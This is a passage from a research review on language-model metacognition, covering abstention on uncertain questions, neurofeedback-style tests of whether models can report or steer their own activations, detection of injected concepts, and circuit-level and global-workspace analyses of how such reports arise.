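AbstentionBench (2025) measures whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer. A model could do well on it by recognising faulty questions, without assessing what it knows.

### Learning to abstain or filtering answers

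Developers can train a model to decide when to abstain, or they can let it answer every question and have a separate program withhold low-confidence answers, which places control outside the model. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on factual questions using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

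A fair comparison of two systems that can abstain requires both to answer the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second may be just as good at detecting its errors, because it might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

Even when models are compared at the same share of questions answered, training can reduce errors in two ways. The model may learn to answer more questions correctly, or get better at choosing which answers to withhold. Suppose a model originally gets 40 questions out of 100 wrong. After training, it answers 60 and withholds 40. It used to get 30 of the withheld questions wrong, and it has corrected a net 4 errors among the 60 it answers. That leaves 40 − 30 − 4 = 6 errors in 60 answers, an error rate of 10%.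 Only the 30 withheld errors are evidence of better abstention.

Zhang and colleagues applied this analysis to TruthRL, a method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. An external filter based on agreement across samples did about as well, at 84.6%, while one based on token probabilities reached 59.5%. Training had therefore taught the models when to abstain, but no better than applying a threshold to a good confidence score. Most of TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better.

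TruthRL also gave developers little control over how cautious the model became. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns $a$, a model with probability $p$ of being correct should answer when $p - (1-p) > a$, that is, when $p > (1+a)/2$. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for abstaining should produce thresholds of 75%, 50% and 25%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with these rewards, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 77%, 78% and 79% of one set of trivia questions under the three rewards.

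They therefore propose to train the model only for accuracy and leave abstention to an outside filter, whose threshold anyone can adjust later. With a correctness probe as the filter, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at the same share of questions answered, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and the method did slightly worse on average on the other two models. Training for accuracy also often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, but a probe refitted after training worked about as well as before.

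Moon tried to train a model to follow the threshold itself. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained with four thresholds and more examples, answered less as the threshold rose, as intended. But both versions lost their caution when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. At a threshold of 0.75, the first version went from answering 1% of questions to more than 93%. The second version also went back to answering 93%.

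Such instructions don't affect an outside threshold in the same way, because the program applies it after the model has answered. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers released, but it works well only if the confidence score means what the program's designer assumes. Moon calibrated the models' probability of "true" on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set, which also covered less popular subjects. The program released 29% of the models' answers, and so many were wrong that it would have scored higher by withholding them all.

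## Whether models can read and change their own activations

The experiments on confidence and abstention concern only signals of whether an answer is likely to be right. Other researchers use a method from neuroscience. They pick a pattern in a model's activations, sometimes an arbitrary one, and test whether the model can report or change it.

### Neurofeedback

In a neurofeedback experiment, a person watches a live measurement of her own brain activity and tries to change it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which researchers try to change how much a participant likes certain faces. They first train a classifier to predict her ratings of faces from her brain scans. They then show her a face and a circle, and ask her to make the circle as large as possible. The classifier turns each scan into a score that sets the circle's size. Nobody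 tells her what the score measures, so she has to learn by trial and error how to make the circle grow. After many trials, the researchers test whether her brain activity has moved toward the pattern for faces she likes, and whether she now rates neutral faces as more attractive.

The face on the screen stays the same, so she can't enlarge the circle by looking at a nicer face. But the scanner does part of the monitoring for her. If she succeeds, she can control the activity using a display, but she may still be unable to sense it without one.

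In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models and tested monitoring and control separately. They note that people and animals have learned to control single neurons, though such training usually takes hours or days. The models had to learn from examples in a single prompt, with their weights fixed.

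### Predicting labels taken from activations

Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. They ran each sentence through the model, averaged one layer's activations over the sentence's tokens to get a vector $\bar{h}$, and measured how far that vector extends along a chosen direction $w$:

$$a = w \cdot \bar{h}.$$

A sentence got the label 1 if $a$ was above the median and 0 if it was below. The prompt listed up to 256 sentences with their labels and described each label as a score of the model's "brain" activation. In the monitoring task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

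Ji-An and colleagues tried two kinds of direction. One came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences, so it had a clear meaning. The others were *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most, ranked by how much variation each accounts for. The researchers used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512, most of which had little to do with morality. The seven models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

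Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better when given more examples. It learned the morality labels fastest, and it predicted early components better than late ones. A classifier with full access to the activations predicted the same labels much better than the model did. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns to classify the sentences without reading its own activations. The sentence determines the activations, so a label computed from them can also be predicted from the sentence. If cruel acts are labelled 0 and kind acts 1, the model can learn that rule as it would any other classification. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

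Singh and colleagues first removed the meaning from the labels by shuffling the moral judgments before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction along which each sentence had a definite value, but that direction was unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. This test might be unfair, because the activations have more dimensions than the prompt had examples, so even an observer with full access to the activations could struggle to identify an arbitrary direction. They therefore repeated the test on a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, using enough examples to determine the direction. Accuracy was still low.

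A simple classifier trained on the vectors that represent a sentence's words before the first layer processes them matched or beat the models' own predictions of the first principal component. Results for other components were similar, so an outsider who saw only the text could have predicted the components as well as the models did.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and others on conflicting information. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict which of three groups its activations fell into, based on how strongly they encoded "Paris" or "Rome". When the task was to predict how strongly the true answer was encoded, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the word vectors for "France" and "Rome" reached 50% and 57%, so the words alone contain enough information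 to do the task. The comparison doesn't show that the classifiers learn more efficiently, because they had 450 training sentences while the models had 30 examples.

These controls show that a correct prediction is not evidence that a model has access to its activations if the model could have inferred the answer from the text. They don't prove that the models lack such access.

### What only the model could know

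Nelson, Narens and their co-workers faced the same problem with people, and compared each Target with an Observer who had watched the Target try to answer. Aoki and colleagues set a similar standard for language models. A model has *strict privileged access* to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who knows only its input and output text can't.

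A model's apparent self-knowledge can come from text that another model could interpret equally well. Aoki and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a model could report its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues found that the report followed the style of the text. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as accurately.

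Evidence from models predicting their own behaviour is harder to interpret. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and each did so better than another model could. But a model could work out the answer it would give and then read the property off that answer, without representing anything about its own processing. Song and colleagues also found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, which could explain the advantage, since a model is most similar to itself.

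Singh and colleagues consider a study by Plunkett and others the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as condos or holidays on behalf of 100 fictional people. Each person gave five attributes random weights, which never appeared in the training data. In separate conversations, the two models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their reports correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training could not infer the weights from common sense, and their reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

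An observer of one conversation couldn't have known the weights, although one who sampled many choices could have estimated them. The result is still only weak evidence of monitoring, because the weights are lasting traits that the models acquired in training, and training may also have stored a description of those traits. A model could know the weights from that description without monitoring its current choice.

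### Detecting an injected concept

An experimenter can rule out clues in the text by changing the activations directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. To get a concept vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt to talk about dust, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations while the model read the question and answered.

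Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, and neither did the other eight models. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection by noticing that it kept writing about the concept.

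Several simpler explanations failed. The vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making the model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed an injection because doing so let it mention the word. When the prompt invited it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials.

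Success depended on training and on the strength of the injection. Models trained only to predict text, and not as assistants, detected injections no more often than they gave false alarms. Opus 4.1 usually did not detect an injection that was too weak. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the answer, and the model claimed, for example, that there was a speck of dust.

Another experiment tested whether models consult earlier activations when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, the model more often said that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting a different concept, or injecting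 the concept of bread after the reply, didn't have this effect.

The timing suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say the word. But these activations need not represent an intention. The injection altered the activations for the sentence itself, so the model may have judged that "bread" was a natural reply to a sentence that now seemed related to bread. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for detecting an injected thought, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

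### A prompt in place of an injection

A model could detect an injection without recognising that its activations had been changed. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual only on the trials with an injection, so a model that reacted to anything unusual would get the same score as one that recognised an intervention.

Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities with a third kind of trial. They opened the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it, which would make the model's state unusual without an injection. They tested five open models, using the layer and strength at which each detected injections most accurately.

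When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also classified prompt trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials but reported one on 11% of injection trials and 49% of prompt trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

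Singh and colleagues then added "prompt manipulation" as an option. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Model chose "nothing" | Model chose "injection" | Model chose "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added lines about a concept | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model chose "injection" more often after real injections than after added lines, so its answers carried some information about the difference. But it called real injections "prompt manipulation" almost as often as "injection", and it missed most of the manipulated prompts, which it could have identified by reading them. With the other version of the instructions, it did about as well as chance and chose "injection" too often.

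The choice of layer may have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues injected the concept at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers, because detection was most accurate there. A vector added that close to the input may have much the same effect as an added word. Lindsey's injections worked best at much later layers. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the new test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models might still pass it.

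A model that detects only that something is odd could still name the injected concept, as Lindsey required, because injecting a vector for "dust" also makes the word "dust" more likely. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected that something was wrong but couldn't reliably name the concept, and often guessed a common word.

The evidence on monitoring shows that, in a minority of trials and under artificial conditions, some models' reports depend on activations that the text doesn't reveal. It doesn't show that the reports draw on information more specific than "something is unusual". It also leaves open whether the model represents its own state as such, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense.

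### Changing activations by choosing what to write

Ji-An and colleagues tested control with the same labelled examples. They asked the model to imitate one of the two labels and measured whether its activations moved the right way along the chosen direction. In the *explicit* task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the *implicit* task, the researchers gave it a randomly chosen sentence, and the model could change only how it processed it. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average values under the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of the values.

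The models partly succeeded at both tasks. Effects were largest for the morality direction and larger for early principal components than for late ones. They were much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and in Llama 3.1 8B they were close to zero in the early layers. Larger models generally had more control than smaller ones, and Llama models had more than Qwen models of similar size.

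A prompt aimed at one direction also moved others, so Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target by the average effect across directions. This ratio averaged above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. They infer that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than its activations have. But the ratio doesn't show that a model can move each of those dimensions separately, and a prompt aimed at an early component usually moved that component less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

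The explicit task has the same flaw as the monitoring task. A model that has worked out that label 1 goes with kind acts can write about a kind act, and its activations will change to match. Lindsey and Aoki et al. both point out that supplying the sentence doesn't fully solve this. The model may still prepare to write something kind, and its activations may reflect that plan while it processes the researchers' words.

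*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences. In each session, a *writer* model tried to raise or lower a score computed from the activations of a *subject* model. The researchers supplied the first sentence, and the writer produced the next 19, seeing the score after each one. Each of five models wrote for all five, including itself. If a model can use its own activations to choose sentences, it should control its own score better than an equally skilled outside model does.

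Baldelli and colleagues used 42 scores. Six measured concepts such as sentiment, which any writer could guess. The rest had no obvious relation to the text, such as random mixtures of principal components or how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. On each scale, 100 points covered the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of ordinary sentences. Activations drift as a conversation grows, so they subtracted the change seen in matching sessions that displayed random scores.

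Some writers are more skilled than others, and some subjects are easier to move. They therefore fitted

$$\text{effect of writer } W \text{ on subject } S \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

to the 20 pairs of different models, where $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ the writer's skill and $b_S$ how easily the subject's scores move. They then used the formula to predict how far each model should move its own scores without any special access. If the average effect were 8 points, for example, a writer 10 points better than average working on a subject 2 points harder to move should achieve 16, and anything above that would suggest an advantage.

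By the last sentence, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models had moved theirs by less than one. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. With only five models, the comparison could miss a small advantage, but it shows that a writer can learn from the scores alone which sentences raise an obscure score. A large effect in the explicit task is therefore not evidence of access to activations.

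### Control with the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues tested whether a model could change its activations without changing its words. They told the model to maximise a score while replying with the same sentence on each of 50 turns. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and they gave the model no hint of what it measured. A positive sentence earned a high score in some sessions and a low score in others, and in a third set the scores were random. A model that can control its activations should move them in opposite directions in the first two sets of sessions.

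Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models at five layers each. They also asked the models to classify the fixed sentence, for example as positive or negative, in case the training had changed their judgment. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so many, since they had corrected for the number of tests. The results were uneven, with sentiment accounting for 24 of the 45 and one model, Qwen3-8B, for 19. Every effect size was below 0.5. If scores were normally distributed, an effect size of 0.5 would mean that the average session in one condition scored higher than only about 69% of sessions in the other, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

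Some of the sentiment results may not reflect control. The activations drifted toward positive sentiment in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. This drift would raise the scores of a model rewarded for positivity and lower those of a model rewarded for negativity. Rising scores, as good news in the conversation, could themselves make the sentence seem more positive, and falling scores could do the reverse.

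Baldelli and colleagues used a design less open to this problem. They kept their 42 scores, most of which have no connection with good or bad news, and placed a fixed sentence in the model's reply on each of 30 turns. They measured control as

$$(\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{maximise}} - (\text{real} - \text{random})_{\text{minimise}},$$

where "real" and "random" are the model's average scores in sessions that displayed its true scores or random ones. Suppose that true feedback raises the score by 0.9 points when the model is trying to maximise it and lowers it by 0.9 when the model is trying to minimise it. The difference is then 1.8 points. Subtracting the random sessions removes any effect of the instruction alone, so a positive result means that the model responded to the feedback.

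Three of the ten models showed such an effect: Qwen3.5-27B (1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma-4-31B (0.4). For the other seven, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and persisted, whether or not the prompt explained how the score worked. In Gemma, it appeared only near the end, and only with the explanation. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently when it is maximising than when it is minimising, so Gemma's effect, the smallest, is the least certain.

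Models change their activations more readily when the prompt names the target. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. In all nine models, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Mentioning the word without asking the model to think about it, as in "I often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none, so the models were responding to more than the presence of the word.

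The control was imperfect, since most models still represented the word more strongly than unrelated words when told not to think about it, much as people do when told not to think of a white bear. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded before the final layer, so the model could represent the word without becoming more likely to write it. In some older models, the representation lasted through the final layer, which suggests that it was partly preparation for writing the word.

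The evidence on control still supports the claim that a model can change how it processes a fixed sentence. Many models do so when the target is named. When the model gets only an unexplained score, the effect is small and has so far been found in only a few models. Neither result requires the model to monitor its own activations. Lindsey's instruction names the target, but the model isn't told whether it has succeeded, so this is control without feedback. The neurofeedback experiments do provide feedback, but the researchers read the activations and print the result in the conversation. No experiment of either kind shows a model reading an internal state for itself and then correcting it.

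## Whether one forward pass can contain a separate meta level

During a forward pass, information travels up the layers and never back down. A small example with three layers and two tokens shows what this permits:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | C1 | C2 |
| Layer 2 | B1 | B2 |
| Layer 1 | A1 | A2 |

Each entry is a vector of activations. To compute C2, layer 3 reads B2 and, through attention, B1. It can also read much of what layer 1 computed, because each layer adds its result to a running vector called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

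Suppose B1 contains a mistake, such as the wrong city for a landmark, and layer 3 detects it while computing C2. Layer 3 can't change B1 or run layer 2 again. It can add a vector to C2 that cancels the effect of the mistake there, or one that makes "I'm not sure" more likely as the next token. C1 stays wrong, because information can't flow from token 2 back to token 1. Monitoring is therefore possible within a pass, but control can affect only computation that hasn't happened yet.

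The architecture also helps a forward pass meet the fourth of the five tests, that the object level should not model the meta level, because within a pass earlier layers receive no input from later ones.

Depth can partly make up for the missing loop. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that successive layers carry out successive steps, which may imitate activity that unfolds over time in the brain. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers. A late layer could in principle check an early layer's result in the same way. But the number of layers is fixed, so a pass can't take extra steps when a check fails.

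A signal's position in the network also limits what a model can report about it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained a small Llama model to report how active one of its neurons had been at an earlier token. They then replaced the neuron's activation and checked whether the report changed to match. Reports usually matched the natural values but often did not reflect the replacements, so the model must have been inferring the activation from other cues. For neurons in layer 2, reports correlated with the replacement values at up to 0.86. For neurons in late layers, reports were no better than chance except at the final token. A late-layer activation has few layers left to carry it to the token where the model reports, which would explain this result.

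### A second network that places wagers

In *Know Thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used pairs of neural networks to show that one network can learn to monitor another. The first network learns a task. The second receives information about the first network's states and learns to place a high or low wager on whether its answer is right. A wager that tracks correctness is a confidence signal, and the second network needs no concept of a mind to produce it. This design demonstrates monitoring, but control would also require the wager to affect what the system does, for example by making it withhold answers that receive low wagers.

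When a second network monitors the first, the boundary between the levels is clear because the second network has its own units, weights and training signal. A transformer has no such division. The layers that might do the monitoring also do much of the work on the task, and a single training objective adjusts all of them. Training therefore doesn't directly reward accurate monitoring, so monitoring will develop only if it improves the outputs that training does reward.

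Shared training can also change the object level to suit the meta level. Tang and colleagues trained only the model's processing of the question about the neuron and left its processing of the text unchanged. Reports of natural values stayed accurate, but reports of replaced values fell to chance even for early layers. They infer that the model must change how it processes the text before it can report some of its own signals. When they trained the whole model on replaced values as well as natural ones, its reports followed the replacements much better.

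A model can learn to detect some changes to its activations without a separate monitoring objective. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how open models detect concepts injected into their activations. They compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved at successive stages of training. The version trained only to predict text couldn't distinguish trials with injections from normal ones, and neither could the next version, trained to imitate example responses. The ability appeared after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

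Macar and colleagues then repeated the DPO step themselves with 5,000 pairs. After training, the rate of reported detections was 14.4 percentage points higher with an injection than without one. With shuffled preferences, the difference was 0.6 points. Training on any single subject area they tried produced some ability to detect injections, and no particular area was necessary. Much of the improvement came from eliminating false alarms, so this training may have taught the model to answer "no" by default.

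### Representations about representations

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires a *second-order* representation, which attributes some property to the model's task-related representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Reading one's own activations isn't enough, in their view, because every computation in a language model does that, including ones nobody calls introspection, such as classifying a review as positive.

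A separate meta level within one forward pass can be compared to *reflection* in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding two numbers. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them, such as by looking up each number's type and choosing a different operation. A transformer always uses its activations as an ordinary program uses its values, and the dispute is over whether it also forms descriptions of those activations that it can act on.

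Accurate reports can't settle whether one forward pass contains a separate meta level. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector's size, or *norm*, exceeds a threshold. If tampering makes vectors larger, the rule will be reliable. It will also meet their requirement of privileged access, because someone who saw only the text couldn't apply it, yet on their view it doesn't monitor the state as such.

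A defender of Nelson and Narens can reply that their framework is functional and requires only monitoring and control. If a thermostat's single number can qualify as a model, so can a norm. The rule would then monitor the activations, and it would also control them if its warning stopped the answer. Singh and colleagues could accept much of this. They acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally. Their objection is to the stronger reading that a term like "introspective awareness" suggests.

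But requiring only two flows sets the standard too low. LayerNorm, the rescaling operation that entropy neurons use, measures the size of an activation vector and changes what follows, so on the weakest functional reading every layer with LayerNorm would have a meta level. The third test has to exclude such cases by requiring the signal to represent something about how the task is going, such as whether the answer is likely to be wrong. The size of a vector does this only if unusual sizes correlate with errors.

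Singh and colleagues treat separability as a practical sign of a second-order process, though not as part of its definition. If researchers can disturb the introspective mechanism while the task mechanism keeps working, they have some reason to think there are two mechanisms. This test requires looking inside the model, as several studies have done.

### Circuits that hold back a report

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B reports an injected concept. They replaced parts of the model with *transcoders*, separate networks that approximate a layer's computation using a large set of interpretable features. In tests of 500 concepts, each injected at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injection on about 39% of injection trials and never when nothing was injected.

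They found two kinds of features. *Gate* features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. *Evidence carriers*, most common just after the injection, suppress the gates and become more active as the injection gets stronger. When enough of them are active, the model reports an injection instead of giving its default "No".

Interventions support this account. Returning the top gates to their normal values during an injection lowered the report rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their injected values into normal trials made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Disabling the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and disabling only the top-ranked ones had little effect on reports.

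Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms. When Macar and colleagues made the model begin its answer by saying it had detected an injected concept, returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model could often name an injected concept even when, without that opening, it would have denied the injection.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined *attention heads* rather than transcoders, which may not match the model's real computation. Attention heads are the units in an attention layer that each draw information from earlier positions independently. A prompt listed ten labelled words, and the researchers either added a concept vector to the activations at one word or left all the activations unchanged. The model had to give the label of the affected word, or answer "none" if there wasn't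 one. The researchers took the answer from the first output token, so the model couldn't get clues from its own output.

Averaged over six sets of labels, three models identified the right word on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general. They searched the middle layers for 32 heads that together had the largest effect on whether the model reported a change, and called these *gate heads*. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help determine which word the model names.

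To test the heads, they copied outputs between runs with and without an injection:

| Intervention | Answer counted | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, heads unchanged | "None" | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Injection, gate heads set to normal | "None" | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Injection, gate heads normal, router heads injected | "None" | 76% | 54% | 74% |
| No injection, heads unchanged | Any word | 11% | 37% | 12% |
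| No injection, gate heads set to injected values | Any word | 42% | 69% | 63% |

When the gate heads were set to normal, the models usually answered "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. Another test combined gate head outputs from an injection at one word with router head outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3% to 5%. The two roles aren't fully separate, since the router heads also had some effect on whether the models reported a change.

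Macar and colleagues found that disabling whole attention layers had little effect, while Zou and colleagues found a few influential attention heads. Different tasks probably explain the discrepancy, because locating an injection requires attention to carry information from the affected word to the end of the prompt.

### Judging the gates

Both circuits pass the first test, because the injection changes the signals that reach the gates. The size of the change matters less than how strongly the gates respond to it. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the concepts that models located well produced only slightly larger changes than those they located badly, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22. The gate heads' responsiveness to those changes differed more, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80.

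The second test is harder to apply. Changing the gates changes whether the model reports an injection, but reporting is the only task in these experiments, so there is no other process, such as solving a problem, for the gates to stop or correct. They control the expression of a monitoring signal, but nobody has shown that they also control the process being monitored.

The evidence on the third test rules out the simple norm rule. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size, the models named a word about as often as they did with no injection and almost never named the right one. Macar and colleagues also found that vector size did not explain why the model detected some concepts much more often than others.

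The concept vectors also do more than push the model toward "yes". A vector that did only that should push toward "no" when reversed, but for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when Macar and colleagues added the difference between the two vectors and when they added its opposite.

A good anomaly detector would be sensitive to changes in many directions. Zou and colleagues argue that the random vectors count against a *generic* detector, which should react to any large change. But a detector could be tuned to the kinds of anomaly that concepts produce without representing them as changes to the model's own state.

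Zou and colleagues treat anomaly detection and introspection as compatible. They adopt Lindsey's criterion that a model must recognize its state internally before putting it into words, and argue that the gates provide indirect evidence of this, since location information alone doesn't produce a report. This shows that a report needs two signals, but an ordinary circuit can also require two inputs, so it doesn't show that either signal is about the model's state in Singh and colleagues' sense.

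The fifth test requires changing the monitoring signal and the rule for acting on it separately. Setting the gate heads to normal doesn't do this, because they both carry evidence of the injection and affect the report. Macar and colleagues came closer by removing a direction in Gemma's activations that normally makes it refuse requests. With a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. This resembles a person lowering her criterion for reporting what she already senses. But some evidence carriers were less closely related to detection after the change, so the signal behind the reports may have changed too.

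By the third test, the cached confidence signal at the newline after an answer is a better candidate for a meta level than the injection circuits, because it concerns the model's performance on a task. The circuits are better understood, but they respond to a disturbance that never occurs in normal use.

### Concepts a model is ready to name

Gurnee and colleagues investigated which of a model's internal representations it can put into words, and whether it uses the same ones to reason. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving the activations slightly in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. They averaged over a thousand texts to separate concepts the model could readily name in general from those that lead to a word only in a particular context.

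Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that these directions describe the *J-space*. In their analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

This small part has a large effect on reports and reasoning. When asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although the word was not in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. In a test of verbal report, swapping the J-space part of a concept's representation put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining part, which held about 93% of the variance, did so on 5% of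 trials.

Other processes continue without the J-space. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model's report about a text can therefore depend on a different representation from the one that guides its writing.

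Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of a *global workspace* in the brain inspired the study, distinguish *global availability* from *self-monitoring*. Information is globally available when many processes can use it. A system monitors itself when it gathers information about itself, such as how confident it is or whether it has made an error. They consider global availability well supported in Claude but see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. "Spider" in the J-space is about an animal, so using it in reasoning doesn't show that the model monitors that reasoning.

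The J-space also fits the two-level framework poorly. Many components write to it and many read from it, so it is more like a notice board than a supervisor. Nelson and Narens's fourth test requires an asymmetry between the levels, and a shared format doesn't create one. Some components might use the J-space to monitor others, but researchers would have to identify them.

The J-space may even lose information that monitoring needs. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two countries, such as France and China, in varying proportions to make a sentence ambiguous between them. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they were usually close to those for one country or the other. A monitor that read only these later activations could identify that country but might not detect how evenly the two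 had been mixed, unless other parts of the activations preserved that information.

The clearest candidate for an error signal is the word "damn", which appeared in the J-space when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. That failure is internal, so the word could reflect the model's own processing. To establish monitoring, researchers would need to show that the word appears reliably after failures and not after successes. To establish control, they would need to show that removing it changes what the model does next. Dehaene and Naccache also call for tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge.

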